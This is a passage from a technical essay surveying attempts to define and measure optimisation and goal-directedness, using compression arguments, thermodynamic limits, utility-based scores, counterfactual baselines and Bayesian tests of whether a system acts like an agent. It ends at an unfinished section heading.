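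One reader asked Altair whether "non-random" meant compressible with or without loss of detail, and whether it depended on who did the compressing. Altair meant lossless compression, and said that Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on the observer, apart from the choice of computer. He also expected optimising for any computable ordering to reduce the state's complexity, but the draft has only a note in place of the argument.

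### The cost of describing an ordering

Much of the missing argument appears in work by Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*. They consider a finite set of candidates and a computable function f that scores them. A program can list every candidate, score each one, sort them from best to worst, and print the one at rank r. It needs descriptions of the set, the function and the rank, so

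K(x | n) ≤ K(set | n) + K(f | n) + K(r | n) + a constant,

where "| n" means that the program receives the size of the problem, n, for free. The set is often simple even if its members aren't. For example, a short program can print all strings of n bits, although most of them have no description much shorter than themselves.

The program uses f only to sort the candidates, so the bound also applies to Altair's orderings. If all n-bit states are equally likely and x scores b bits, x is among the best 2^(n − b) states, and its rank takes about n − b bits to describe. It follows that, apart from small terms,

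bits by which x can be compressed ≥ b − length of the ordering's description.

Suppose somebody arranges 1,000 coins to show all heads, and the ordering is "more heads is better". The score is 1,000 bits and the ordering takes only a few bits to describe, so the final state must be highly compressible. If somebody instead sees a jumbled arrangement and then ranks it first, the score is again 1,000 bits, but the ordering's description is just as long, as with Yudkowsky's 30 coin flips. The result is therefore no evidence against chance. This answers the problem of arbitrary targets without excluding any ordering.

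Altair gives a reason to expect real optimising processes to have compact orderings. If a process stores its ordering, the ordering must be much smaller than a complete state, because the process is itself part of the state. But a stored target can still be complicated. Suppose a crew lays 1,000 black and white tiles according to a randomly generated plan. The finished wall looks random by itself, so an observer who describes only the wall will find no evidence of a target. But the wall and the plan together can be compressed by about 1,000 bits, because one is a copy of the other.

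### When the best state is simple

If the set and the function are both simple, the best state must have low Kolmogorov complexity. For example, ranking strings by their number of 1s puts the string of all 1s first. Dingle and Hutter also give an example from biology. RNA molecules fold into patterns of bonds, and if we rank the patterns by how many RNA sequences fold into each, the pattern with no bonds comes first.

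A state with low Kolmogorov complexity may still look complicated. If strings are ranked by how closely they match the first n binary digits of π, the best string has no visible pattern. Dingle and Hutter expect such cases to be uncommon in physics, citing the computer scientist Paul Vitányi's argument that the functions physical systems minimise are unlikely to contain universal computers. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022), which gives the same argument from ranks, notes that chaotic systems may be an exception.

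A complicated function can have a complicated best state. For example, ranking strings by how closely they match a random string puts that random string first. But the complicated details don't always affect which state is best. Suppose each pair of switches has its own positive weight, which is added to a total only when both switches are on. Listing the weights may take many bits, but the total is highest when every switch is on.

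The worst state under a simple ordering is also simple, since "last" is as easy to describe as "first". This is a problem for Altair's expectation that optimisation reduces complexity. If somebody turns 1,000 coins from all tails to all heads, the state gains 1,000 bits of optimisation, but its complexity starts and ends low. If they turn the coins over in a random order, complexity rises for the first half of the process. Optimisation therefore reduces complexity from a typical starting state, but not from every one.

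Reaching a simple state also doesn't show which ordering a system was moving up. Dingle and Hutter show that two unrelated simple functions are far more likely to have the same best state than two random functions, because few states are simple. For example, among binary strings of a given length, the string of all 1s has the most 1s, the largest numerical value and the longest unbroken run. Somebody who sees only this string can reject chance as an explanation, but can't tell which of these properties was the target, or whether there was one.

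### Limits of the test

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every state. An observer can run all programs up to a certain length for a limited time and keep the shortest one that prints the state, but a shorter one might be among those that haven't finished. There is also no general way to prove that a state is very complex. If there were, a short program could find such a proof and print the state it was about, which would give that state a short description and contradict the proof. An observer can therefore show that a state is simple, but can't rule out a hidden pattern in one that looks random.

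Complexity also depends on the computer that runs the programs. Switching computers changes it by at most the length of an interpreter that lets one run the other's programs. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that even an interpreter of 12 gibibytes would change a system's entropy by less than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin, which is negligible for a macroscopic object. But the change can be much larger than the 3 bits needed to identify any of the eight cells. Somebody could choose a computer on which the shortest program prints "6".

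The test therefore needs a much longer row. Suppose it has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cells, with WALL's wall in the middle, and the marker starts on a random cell (in the left half for WALL). Given the length of the row, the marker's cell typically has these complexities:

| Rule | At the start | After 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | About 1,000 bits | A few bits |
| FROZEN | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits |
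| LOOP | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits |
| WALL | About 999 bits | About 999 bits |

Only SLOPE makes the marker's position much simpler, but the test has to cover many starting cells. If FROZEN's marker starts on the last cell, its final position is simple even though the rule did nothing. If SLOPE's marker starts on cell 1, its position is simple at both the start and the end.

The test detects departures from chance, which can have causes other than optimisation, so simple attractors also pass. Dingle and Hutter mention crystals as low-energy states that keep some of the symmetry of physical laws. A crystal's repeating structure is much easier to describe than the jumble of atoms it formed from. A ball that has rolled to the bottom of a valley also has a very short description, given a description of the valley. The coin that always lands heads need not contain an optimiser, since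 it may have two heads.

Altair suggests two further checks for a localised optimiser. One is whether the process keeps moving up the same ordering in other environments. The other is whether its internal structure includes an explicit criterion, sensors, and actuators that respond to the sensors. He also thinks the arbitrary-target problem matters less in practice, because people who measure optimisation usually have a goal in mind, and they don't worry about systems that optimise for random orderings.

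He only began to apply the complexity test to whole trajectories. He planned to take an easy case first, and noted that infinite orderings can have different shapes. The integers have a lowest member when ranked by distance from zero, but none in their usual order. His notes end there, without a method for inferring either kind of ordering. The distinction probably matters, because a system that minimises distance from zero finishes on a very simple number, whereas one that counts upwards forever mostly passes through numbers with no short description. In the second case the pattern is in the rule, and looking at one late state may not reveal it.

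### Why a closed system can hardly become simpler

The fundamental laws of classical physics are deterministic and reversible, and this severely limits the test. Someone who knows the exact state of a closed system, its rule and the time that has passed can calculate the later state. Someone who knows the later state can run the rule backwards. A description of either state therefore provides a description of the other, and

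|K(later state) − K(earlier state)| ≤ K(rule) + K(elapsed time) + a constant.

The right-hand side is tiny by physical standards. Ebtekar and Hutter assume that the laws of physics have a short description, and calculate that describing any duration up to the age of the universe in Planck times, an extremely small unit, takes at most about 219 bits. A kilogram of water contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, so one bit per molecule would come to more than 10²⁵ bits.

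LOOP is reversible. On the long row, it can move the marker from a cell with no short description to the last cell, which has one, but only if somebody stops it after exactly the right number of steps. Describing that number takes about as many bits as describing the starting cell. Anyone who says that LOOP reached its target has therefore used about that much information to choose when to look.

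SLOPE is not reversible, because it sends both cell 7 and cell 8 to cell 8. If SLOPE describes a real object, something outside the row must preserve the information about which cell the object came from.

Physicists usually describe a system less exactly, by grouping its precise states into larger cells. Its movement between these cells can then be partly random, and this makes a large rise in entropy possible. Ebtekar and Hutter define the entropy of a cell as its Kolmogorov complexity plus the logarithm of its size. They prove that, with a probability greater than 1 − δ, entropy falls by no more than

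K(elapsed time) + log₂(1/δ) + a constant.

A fall of 1,000 bits beyond the other two terms therefore has a probability of less than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the next cell depend only on the present cell. They say it is still an open problem which physical systems approximately satisfy this condition.

The reversibility limit applies long before Flint's sealed chamber decays. Many states of a closed system can never merge into a few. They can only appear to merge in a part of the system or in a description that leaves something out. A definition that starts with the whole system still needs somebody to choose the part in which optimisation will appear.

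### Three ways to pay for order

In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (December 2025), Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar, asks how such a local fall in entropy is possible. The post divides the world into an agent, the subsystem it is optimising, and the rest of the environment. The subsystem's entropy can fall only if the total entropy of all three parts does not decrease.

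Suppose the subsystem is the marker, which is equally likely to be on any of the eight cells, and an agent wants it on cell 8. The marker must lose 3 bits of entropy. The agent can achieve this by releasing heat, storing the information in its memory, or using information it already shares with the marker.

| What the agent uses | Memory's entropy | Marker's entropy | Information they share | Environment's entropy |
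|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Rises by at least 3 |
| Memory | 0 → 3 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Unchanged |
| Shared information | 3 → 3 | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 | Unchanged |

The joint entropy of the memory and the marker is the sum of their entropies minus the information they share, because adding the two would count that information twice. In the last row, the joint entropy is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits before the move and 3 + 0 − 0 = 3 bits afterwards.

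For example, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing each bit of computer memory releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so erasing the marker's 3 bits would release at least 8.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Daniel C notes that if the original state has a pattern, the agent can produce less entropy by compressing the information before releasing it. It has to do this before the heat mixes with its surroundings, because mixing destroys the pattern.

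Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature in a thought experiment, must use memory to lower the entropy of a gas. A partition with a small door divides a room full of gas. The demon opens the door when a particle approaches from the left and closes it when one approaches from the right, so eventually all the particles are on the right. Any of them might have started on either side. Since physics is reversible, something must record where each one started, and that record is in the demon's memory.

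Ebtekar and Hutter break a simplified version of this process into two steps. The demon's memory begins blank and the gas is in state x:

(blank, x) → (x, x) → (x, blank).

The demon first copies the gas's state, x, into its memory, then uses the copy to reset the gas to a blank state. The complexity of the gas and memory together stays about the same throughout, because two copies of x take hardly any more bits to describe than one. The demon can't then blank its memory in the same way, because that would erase the only remaining copy of x.

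The second step by itself is optimisation with *shared information*. A demon that already knows the state of the gas can reset it without adding anything to its memory or releasing heat. In the marker example, an agent that has recorded "cell 3" can move the marker five cells to the right and keep the record. But if the agent and the marker start out independent, the agent has to measure the marker first, and the whole process is then the same as optimisation that uses up memory.

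An agent that uses up memory to optimise will eventually run out of it. Daniel C measures how much more optimising the demon can do by the free space in its memory. If the stored information has a pattern, the demon can compress it and free some space. Otherwise it has to pass the information on, for example by releasing heat.

Ebtekar and Hutter describe an imaginary organism that copies its genome without releasing heat. It swaps zeros in its memory for the random contents of a place in its environment, then copies its genome onto the cleared place. Next, it swaps the random contents for a compressible string, "YummyAlphabetSoup", and compresses this string to get a new supply of zeros. Each step is reversible, and the organism can continue for as long as it finds compressible strings.

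These accounts explain how optimisation is physically possible, but they don't separate optimising systems from simple attractors. A ball settling in a valley releases heat through friction, and a liquid releases heat as it crystallises, but neither involves an agent. The accounts also measure entropy rather than success. A demon that moves all the gas to the left reduces the gas's entropy as much as one that moves it all to the right, regardless of which side somebody wanted it on.

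Daniel C's one conclusion specific to agents is that an agent must store its beliefs physically, and that the information those beliefs share with the environment helps determine what the agent can do. The usual definition of entropy depends on an observer's probabilities, which seems to imply that a demon could do more work because somebody else's opinion changed. Kolmogorov complexity avoids this problem because it is a property of the state itself, once the computer and the level of detail are fixed. If an observer learns what is in the demon's memory, the observer's brain shares information with that memory, and the observer could use it to help clear the memory. The demon's own capacity for work stays the same, but the demon and the observer together can do more.

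## What an ordering cannot compare, and which baseline to use (2022 to 2024)

An ordering of states determines whether one state is better than another, but not always which of two systems optimises better. In May 2024 a participant in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, argued that this makes Altair's definition much less useful than it seems. Systems pass through many states, and their outcomes are often uncertain, so comparing them requires more than a ranking of single states.

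### Choosing when to look

Suppose LOOP competes with SLOW, a version of SLOPE that moves the marker only at every second step. Both start on cell 1, and higher cells are better. After seven steps, LOOP's marker is on cell 8 and SLOW's is on cell 4. One step later, LOOP's marker is back on cell 1 and SLOW's is on cell 5. Which system is ahead therefore depends on when they are compared. If the contest has a last step, that is the natural time, but many systems have no last step. Waiting until a system settles requires a test for settling, and someone has to choose that test too.

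Averaging over time isn't possible with only an ordering, because an average depends on the size of the gaps between states. Numbering the ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on and averaging those numbers assumes that all the gaps are equal, which the critic called an unjustified hack. An ordering does let us pick out the best, worst or median state a system visited. LOOP does as well as SLOPE when we compare their best states, and FROZEN does as well as SLOPE when we compare their worst states from cell 3, since neither FROZEN nor SLOPE ever slips back.

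The median separates all three, but the ordering gives no reason to prefer the median to any other position in the sorted list. Suppose one system spends 60 per cent of its time on cell 5 and the rest on cell 8, while another stays on cell 6. The second has the better median, but the first does better if we compare the highest level each reaches at least a quarter of the time, which is 8 for the first and 6 for the second. The higher the chosen position in the list, the more the comparison favours systems with occasional peaks over stable ones.

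Altair replied that he never aggregates over a trajectory, because the quality of the later states makes the earlier ones irrelevant. If an agent values remembering that something happened, its memory is part of the later state, so an ordering of complete states can account for it. This seems a good answer to the problem of averaging, but it leaves open how late to look. For a system that settles, any late enough time gives the same result.

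For the others, we could prefer a system that, from some step onwards, is never behind and is sometimes ahead. This rule ranks SLOW above LOOP because SLOW's marker reaches cell 8 at step 14 and stays there. It can't rank two copies of LOOP that start on different cells, because they take turns being ahead forever, but there seems to be little reason to rank them.

### Uncertain outcomes

Uncertainty is a more serious problem. In the critic's example, a risky system reaches the best state with probability 0.5 and the third-best with probability 0.5. A steady system reaches the second-best state with probability 0.99 and the fourth-best with probability 0.01. Two sets of utilities that respect the same ordering give opposite results:

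| Utilities, from best state to fourth | Risky system's average | Steady system's average | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 3.00 | 2.98 | Risky |
| 4, 3.9, 1, 0 | 2.50 | 3.86 | Steady |

The risky system's average minus the steady system's is

0.5 × (best − second) − 0.49 × (second − third) + 0.01 × (third − fourth),

where each bracket is a gap in utility. An ordering determines only that every gap is positive. Since one of the terms is subtracted, the total can be positive or negative.

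The multipliers 0.5, −0.49 and 0.01 are the differences between the two systems' chances of reaching a given rank or better. The risky system is more likely to reach the best state (0.5 against 0) and more likely to reach at least the third-best (1 against 0.99), but less likely to reach at least the second-best (0.5 against 0.99). A system that is at least as likely as another to reach every rank or better does at least as well under every utility function that respects the ordering, because no multiplier is in the other system's favour. Economists call this *stochastic dominance*. For example, a system with equal chances of the best and second-best states dominates the risky system.

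An ordering is therefore enough for some comparisons under uncertainty. After ten steps SLOPE's marker is certain to be on cell 8, so SLOPE dominates every other rule if higher is better. The same test extends Altair's definition to random rules like WALL. WALL has no general tendency to move up, because its marker's later distribution dominates the starting position when the marker starts on cell 1, but the starting position dominates when it starts on cell 4.

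We can also compare every pair of systems without utilities, by choosing a threshold and asking which system is more likely to reach it. This rule dates back at least to the mathematician Harald Cramér in 1930. It resembles Flint's definition, with the states at or above the threshold as the target set. But the steady system ranks higher if the threshold is the second-best state, and the risky system ranks higher if it is the best or the third-best. The rule also treats all states at or above the threshold as equally good, so it produces many ties.

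### Bits are utilities too

Yudkowsky's formula seems to make this comparison possible by turning an ordering into numbers. If four states are equally likely by default, reaching them is worth 2, 1, 0.42 and 0 bits, from best to worst. The risky system then scores higher, averaging 1.21 bits to the steady one's 0.99. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Matt MacDermott and a co-author score an action this way, averaging the bits of its possible outcomes.

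But averaging bits treats them as utilities, and the reference distribution determines the gaps between them. Other distributions reproduce the two earlier comparisons:

| Default chances, from best state to fourth | Bits | Risky system | Steady system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2, 1, 0.42, 0 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 12.5%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 6.25%, 0.45%, 43.3%, 50% | 4, 3.9, 1, 0 | 2.50 | 3.86 |

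If the ordering has finitely many ranks, then for any utility function u that respects it and gives the worst state 0, there is a reference distribution that reproduces u. This distribution sets the default chance of reaching a state at least as good as x to 2^−u(x). Choosing a reference distribution therefore means choosing a utility function, perhaps unintentionally. That function is odd, because the value it gives a state depends on how unlikely a state at least that good is by default.

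Altair's counterfactual optimisation doesn't avoid this. It subtracts the starting state's bits and an average over the baseline. Neither depends on which agent we assess, so the agent with the highest expected score is the one with the most expected bits at the chosen time. Summing the bits over many steps, perhaps with less weight on later ones, turns the problem into maximising a reward.

The critic concluded that measuring optimisation will require numerical values anyway, because most real environments are uncertain for us, and that this casts doubt on the usefulness of the ordinal concept. Ranking every pair of uncertain systems by strength does require numerical values, but it doesn't follow that a definition of optimisation needs utilities. We can say that the marker moved from cell 3 to cell 8 without knowing how much better cell 8 is, and even under uncertainty some comparisons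 need only the ordering.

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair says he thinks of utilities as a tool for choosing between gambles, which agents have to do but optimising systems in general need not. Gradient descent, for example, never makes such choices, because it only follows the slope down. Altair adds that he had been working entirely with deterministic systems.

One reader replied that an agent doesn't have to decide which gamble is better, since it could pick one at random. Another wondered whether utilities might also suit a simple process. If a ball rolling down a hill ends up in the large hole twice as often as in the medium one, those frequencies could serve as weights. The second reader acknowledged that it would be rather circular to define the ball's utilities by its typical behaviour and then use them to measure its success.

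### Measuring how much better

MacDermott and his co-author wanted a measure that takes utilities into account. They think an action that achieves the second-best of three outcomes should get more credit when that outcome is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. They also wanted a standard unit, like the one Claude Shannon had provided for information.

Yudkowsky's formula uses the share of default probability on outcomes at least as good as x. Their version uses the share of default expected utility that comes from those outcomes. Because the zero point of utility is arbitrary, they measure each utility from the worst outcome, w:

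−log₂ [ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y at least as good as x ÷ Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all y ].

Here p is the default distribution. Suppose the cells of the row are equally likely and each cell's utility is its number. Cell 8 is 7 units above the worst cell, and the eight cells' distances from the worst add up to 28, so cell 8's share is a quarter and it scores 2 bits. Doubling every utility or adding 100 to each does not change the score.

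Adding an outcome that can never happen does change the score. With an impossible ninth outcome of utility −20, cell 8 scores 2.81 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the distances of the other outcomes from it become almost equal, and the score rises towards Yudkowsky's 3 bits. This contradicts the claim in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that a terrible enough outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. The weakness is still real, because an unreachable outcome can erase the differences in utility that the formula was supposed to include.

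In August 2023 the two followed this up with an impossibility result. They asked for a score that

- varies continuously;
- doesn't depend on the unit of utility;
- doesn't depend on its zero point;
- is zero when an action leaves expected utility at its default level;
- is higher whenever expected utility is higher;
- for a random mixture of two actions, is the same mixture of their scores.

They proved that any such score is expected utility, with zero set at the default and some choice of unit. They considered this too uninteresting to be the measure they wanted.

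For example, we could divide the gain in expected utility by the gap between the best and worst cells. A marker on a random cell has an expected utility of 4.5, so SLOPE scores 3.5 ÷ 7 = 0.5 by moving it to cell 8. It also scores 0.5 in a row of a million cells. If we instead count standard deviations above the default, as a commenter had suggested, SLOPE's score rises only from 1.53 with eight cells to 1.73 with a million. Its score in bits rises from 3 to 19.9.

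Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the last condition, about mixtures. In his proposal, the score is the smallest disturbance to the default distribution that would achieve at least as much expected utility, so disturbing the world more than necessary does not raise an action's score. If we measure disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the default, SLOPE gets the same two scores as under Yudkowsky's formula. (MacDermott and his co-author wrote the divergence the other way round, which makes both scores infinite.) The drawback is that the proposal scores only distributions of outcomes, not single outcomes.

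These proposals all need a default distribution. One commenter found it strange that an algorithm's output should seem less optimised when its designer knows enough to predict it. MacDermott answered with the example of a robot that tidies a room. He gives the room only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits by tidying it. The score doesn't depend on any uncertainty about the robot, and it would rise if he became surer that the room would otherwise stay untidy.

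Another reader objected that the default still exists only in somebody's mind, and that finding the right one is essentially the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but a distribution can reflect this only if somebody already knows how hard each task is. MacDermott suggested replacing the imagined world with a controlled experiment that compares two identical messy rooms, one with the robot and one without. This works for a robot in a room but hardly for natural selection, and it assumes that nothing else will tidy the room when the robot is absent.

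### Holding the optimiser's response fixed

In 2022 Bostock, a LessWrong contributor, began looking for a definition of optimisation that doesn't require imagining the optimiser's absence. The first attempt used a room that can be hot, warm or cold and a thermostat that can set the heating to off, low or high. Suppose the three temperatures are equally likely, and the heating is always off when the room is hot, low when it is warm and high when it is cold. One step later the room is certain to be warm. Bostock compares this with a thermostat that uses the three settings equally often but regardless of the temperature. After one step, the room and thermostat together have 1.6 bits of entropy in the first case and 2.7 in the second, so matching the setting to the temperature removes 1.1 bits.

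A later version uses a *causal network*, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities affect which others. Let P be an earlier quantity, F a later one and A the part that might be an optimiser. The measure compares how much F changes after a tiny change in P when A can respond and when A stays exactly as it was:

optimisation by A = −log₂ [ (change in F per unit change in P, with A responding) ÷ (the same, with A held fixed) ].

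Suppose a thermostat removes 80 per cent of any departure from 20 degrees. A room that starts 10 degrees too warm finishes 2 degrees too warm. If it had started one degree warmer, it would have finished 0.2 degrees warmer. If the cooling had also stayed fixed at the original 8 degrees, the room would have finished a full degree warmer. The ratio of these two differences is 0.2, and the score is 2.32 bits.

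If A doesn't respond to P, holding A fixed makes no difference and the score is zero. A rigid bottle cap therefore scores zero, because it does the same thing wherever the water moves. The measure also needs no ranking of temperatures, since it depends only on whether A makes the later temperature less sensitive to the earlier one. A thermostat that holds the room at 50 degrees scores as well as one that holds it at 20.

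Bostock also tested the measure on the Lorenz system, three linked equations best known for chaotic behaviour. With settings that make all three quantities settle to zero, Bostock calculated negative scores. Bostock thought this important because it means a system can settle down without its parts optimising one another. The measure might therefore exclude simple attractors, but the result depends on what A represents in the network. For a ball in a valley, if A is the valley's shape, it doesn't respond to the ball and scores zero. If A is the force on the ball, it changes with the ball's position, just as the thermostat's cooling changes with the room's temperature, and can score equally well.

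The measure is also very local. One of Bostock's thermostats corrects in proportion to the error when the room is between 24 and 26 degrees, but works at a constant maximum rate outside that range. Rooms at 30 and 31 degrees cool equally fast and stay one degree apart, so the thermostat scores zero there despite working at full power. Adding up the scores over a range of starting temperatures gives a better idea of its power. In one simulation the two changes in F had opposite signs, so the logarithm was not a real number.

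*Briefly Extending Differential Optimization to Distributions* applies the idea to an uncertain starting value. Bostock lets A respond to an independent copy of P, much like the mismatched thermostat, instead of holding A fixed. For an agent that removes 80 per cent of the error, this gives 2.68 bits rather than 2.32, because the random responses add variation. Measuring the spread of F separately for each response gives 2.32 again. Bostock was not sure that the extension is valid. It also doesn't allow several sets of arrows into and out of the agent, which seems to exclude an agent that observes and acts repeatedly.

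### An optimiser with a backup

The two-thermostat case, in which the second takes over if the first fails, shows why the choice of baseline matters. Filan's own example in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* is a game of Go in which he thinks ahead and chooses moves that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan plays very badly or disappears. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win, but nobody would conclude that he is trying to lose.

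MacDermott's controlled experiment gives the wrong answer here, since the side does better without Filan. Bostock's measure works better if the backup is slow to act. Suppose the second thermostat switches on only when the room is three degrees off. A tiny change in the starting temperature won't trigger it, so the first thermostat still gets full credit. If the second responds to every deviation, it makes the correction whenever we hold the first fixed, and the first may score nothing.

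Filan thinks that Flint's definition handles the Go game correctly, perhaps only if the opponent is weaker than he is. The game tends towards a win from many positions, and Shin's presence makes that tendency more robust. But the definition is applied here to the whole system of players and board, so we can't conclude from it that Filan is the one optimising.

One reader doubted that the counterexample works. If Filan cared only about his side winning, failing to let Shin play would be a shortcoming in his optimisation. But he might be optimising strongly for another goal, such as winning by himself or having fun. The reader recognised that reinterpreting his goal this way could justify any behaviour, and proposed allowing only simple goals, an approach the reader credited to Kosoy. However, Filan doesn't know Shin is there, so he can't be blamed for ignoring that option.

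The reader's example of a mistaken agent is a woman who has spent her life in a room with one button. People outside have given her every reason to believe that pressing it creates beautiful paintings, but it destroys them. She loves paintings, so she presses it often. Anyone who looks for the simple goal that her actions best achieve will conclude that she wants paintings destroyed. To avoid this, the reader suggests averaging over all the worlds in which she could have received the same evidence, since in most of them the button creates paintings.

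This average needs a prior over worlds. If we use one prior for every agent, an agent with a different prior will look foolish even when it acts sensibly given its own beliefs. If we use the agent's own prior, we first have to extract it, along with the concepts the agent thinks in. The reader considers this the core problem. It is much harder than watching which way a marker moves, and removing the agent to see what happens wouldn't solve it.

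## Testing whether a goal predicts behaviour (2018 to 2026)

Any behaviour fits some utility function, so finding one that fits is no evidence that a system has a goal. A test that a system can fail is whether assuming it has a goal predicts its behaviour better than an account that mentions no goal. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone can take the *physical stance* and work from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up, or take the *intentional stance*, treating the system as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Dennett held that attributing beliefs and desires to a system is justified when it helps people predict what the system will do.

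Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that gives its outputs, or their probabilities, for each history of inputs. They describe an *agent* by a utility function, and expect it to take whichever action promises the most utility, apart from some mistakes. Before seeing any behaviour, they give "device" and "agent" a probability of one half each. Bayes' theorem then gives

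P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, weighted by their priors, and D is the same average for the device hypotheses.

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without looking ahead. Describing it as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is very short, so Orseau and colleagues think the intentional stance suits it. Hubinger and colleagues' definition would exclude it if it does no internal search.

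### A triangle among four balloons

To test the method, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses were that the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route. Under the device hypotheses, its next move depended only on its last move and what was in the cell ahead, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion deterministic rules. Both classes also allowed for random departures from the predicted moves.

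The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each class assigned to the moves. A smaller number means a better prediction.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
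| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct route to the magenta balloon makes "agent" about 940 times as likely as "device". The slow route to the blue balloon is still strong evidence of an agent, because few devices would reach it. The change of balloons counts as agency only because the agent hypotheses in that test allowed goals to change. With one fixed goal, the figure for "agent" was 92.1, and "device" would have scored better.

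The calculation compares only the two classes it starts with, so it gave the random moves a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device even though neither class predicted them well. A model that gave each of the four directions equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either class.

The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. If the observer includes every possible program, one of them calculates what an agent would do and does it, so the length of that program's description limits how strongly the evidence can favour the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run. This penalty does not apply to the planning in the agent hypotheses, so everything may then look like an agent, and they therefore propose a larger penalty on complicated utility functions. They accept that the final probability is subjective,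 and call their definition of agency "relative".

SLOPE is as borderline a case as the thermostat. Suppose it moves the marker right seven times from cell 1, and that each device has a fixed chance of moving right rather than left, with all chances equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that each agent wants to reach either cell 1 or cell 8 and moves the wrong way at an unknown rate, with all rates equally likely beforehand. The device class and the agent class both give the seven moves a probability of 1/8, so the odds between them stay even.

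A changing target can break the tie. Suppose a sign shows which end of the row has a prize, and the marker moves right seven times to a prize on cell 8, then left seven times to a prize on cell 1. The devices need a separate chance for each reading of the sign, so they give the 14 moves a probability of 1/64. If the possible goals are cell 1, cell 8, the end with the prize and the end without it, the agents give the same moves a probability of about 1/30. The odds are then about two to one in favour of an agent, and they would rise with more trials.

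*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), by Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo, checks for consistency instead of comparing predictions. It takes a problem in which part of the world is hidden, then checks whether the system's internal states work like beliefs about the hidden part and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, develop a similar framework in which a single internal state combines something like a belief with something like a desire. Such a check can rule out a particular combination of beliefs and goal. But passing it is weaker evidence for a goal than predicting better in Orseau and colleagues' comparison, because a simpler account without goals might fit equally well.

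### Scoring a goal against random choice

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the devices with a single alternative, random choice. To use its measure, someone must specify a causal model, a *decision variable* within it (the thing the system might be choosing), and a utility function that the decision might serve.

They then need to know how an agent with that utility function would behave, including one that is not very good at it. For each level of expected utility, they take the policy that reaches this level while being as random as possible in every other respect. For a single decision, these policies choose action a with probability

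π(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b)), summed over all actions b,

where U is expected utility. If β is 0, the choice is completely random. As β rises, the policy chooses better actions more often, and a negative β favours worse ones. The score is the average of

log₂ π(a) − log₂ (1 / number of actions)

over the system's actual choices, using whichever β makes it highest. It measures how much better the goal predicts the choices than chance does.

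In their main example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best β gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, and the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the most possible with two actions, and so does one that always avoids it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could instead give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score. Changing the unit or zero point of utility doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate.

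Now suppose a system chooses among four places, and food is equally likely to be in any of them. The system can see where the food is. Choosing at random scores 0 bits, and the maximum score is 2 bits.

| Behaviour | Goal concerns only where the system ends up | Goal concerns only whether it gets food | Goal may concern any pairing of food location and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
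| Always goes to place 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always goes to the food | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always goes one place past the food | 0 | 0.42 | 2 |

In the last column, every fixed rule gets the maximum score, which is the arbitrary-target problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by measuring goals about selected variables that exclude the system's own actions. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. For the same reason, they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would be uninformative.

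Requiring the goal to concern outcomes doesn't always help. "Where the system ends up" is an outcome, but each action leads to a different place, so a utility function over places can fit any choice as easily as one over actions. If we watched a single choice with the food in place 1, we couldn't tell a system whose goal is to reach food from one whose goal is to reach place 1. The two goals predict different behaviour only when the food is somewhere else.

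### Walking beside a cliff

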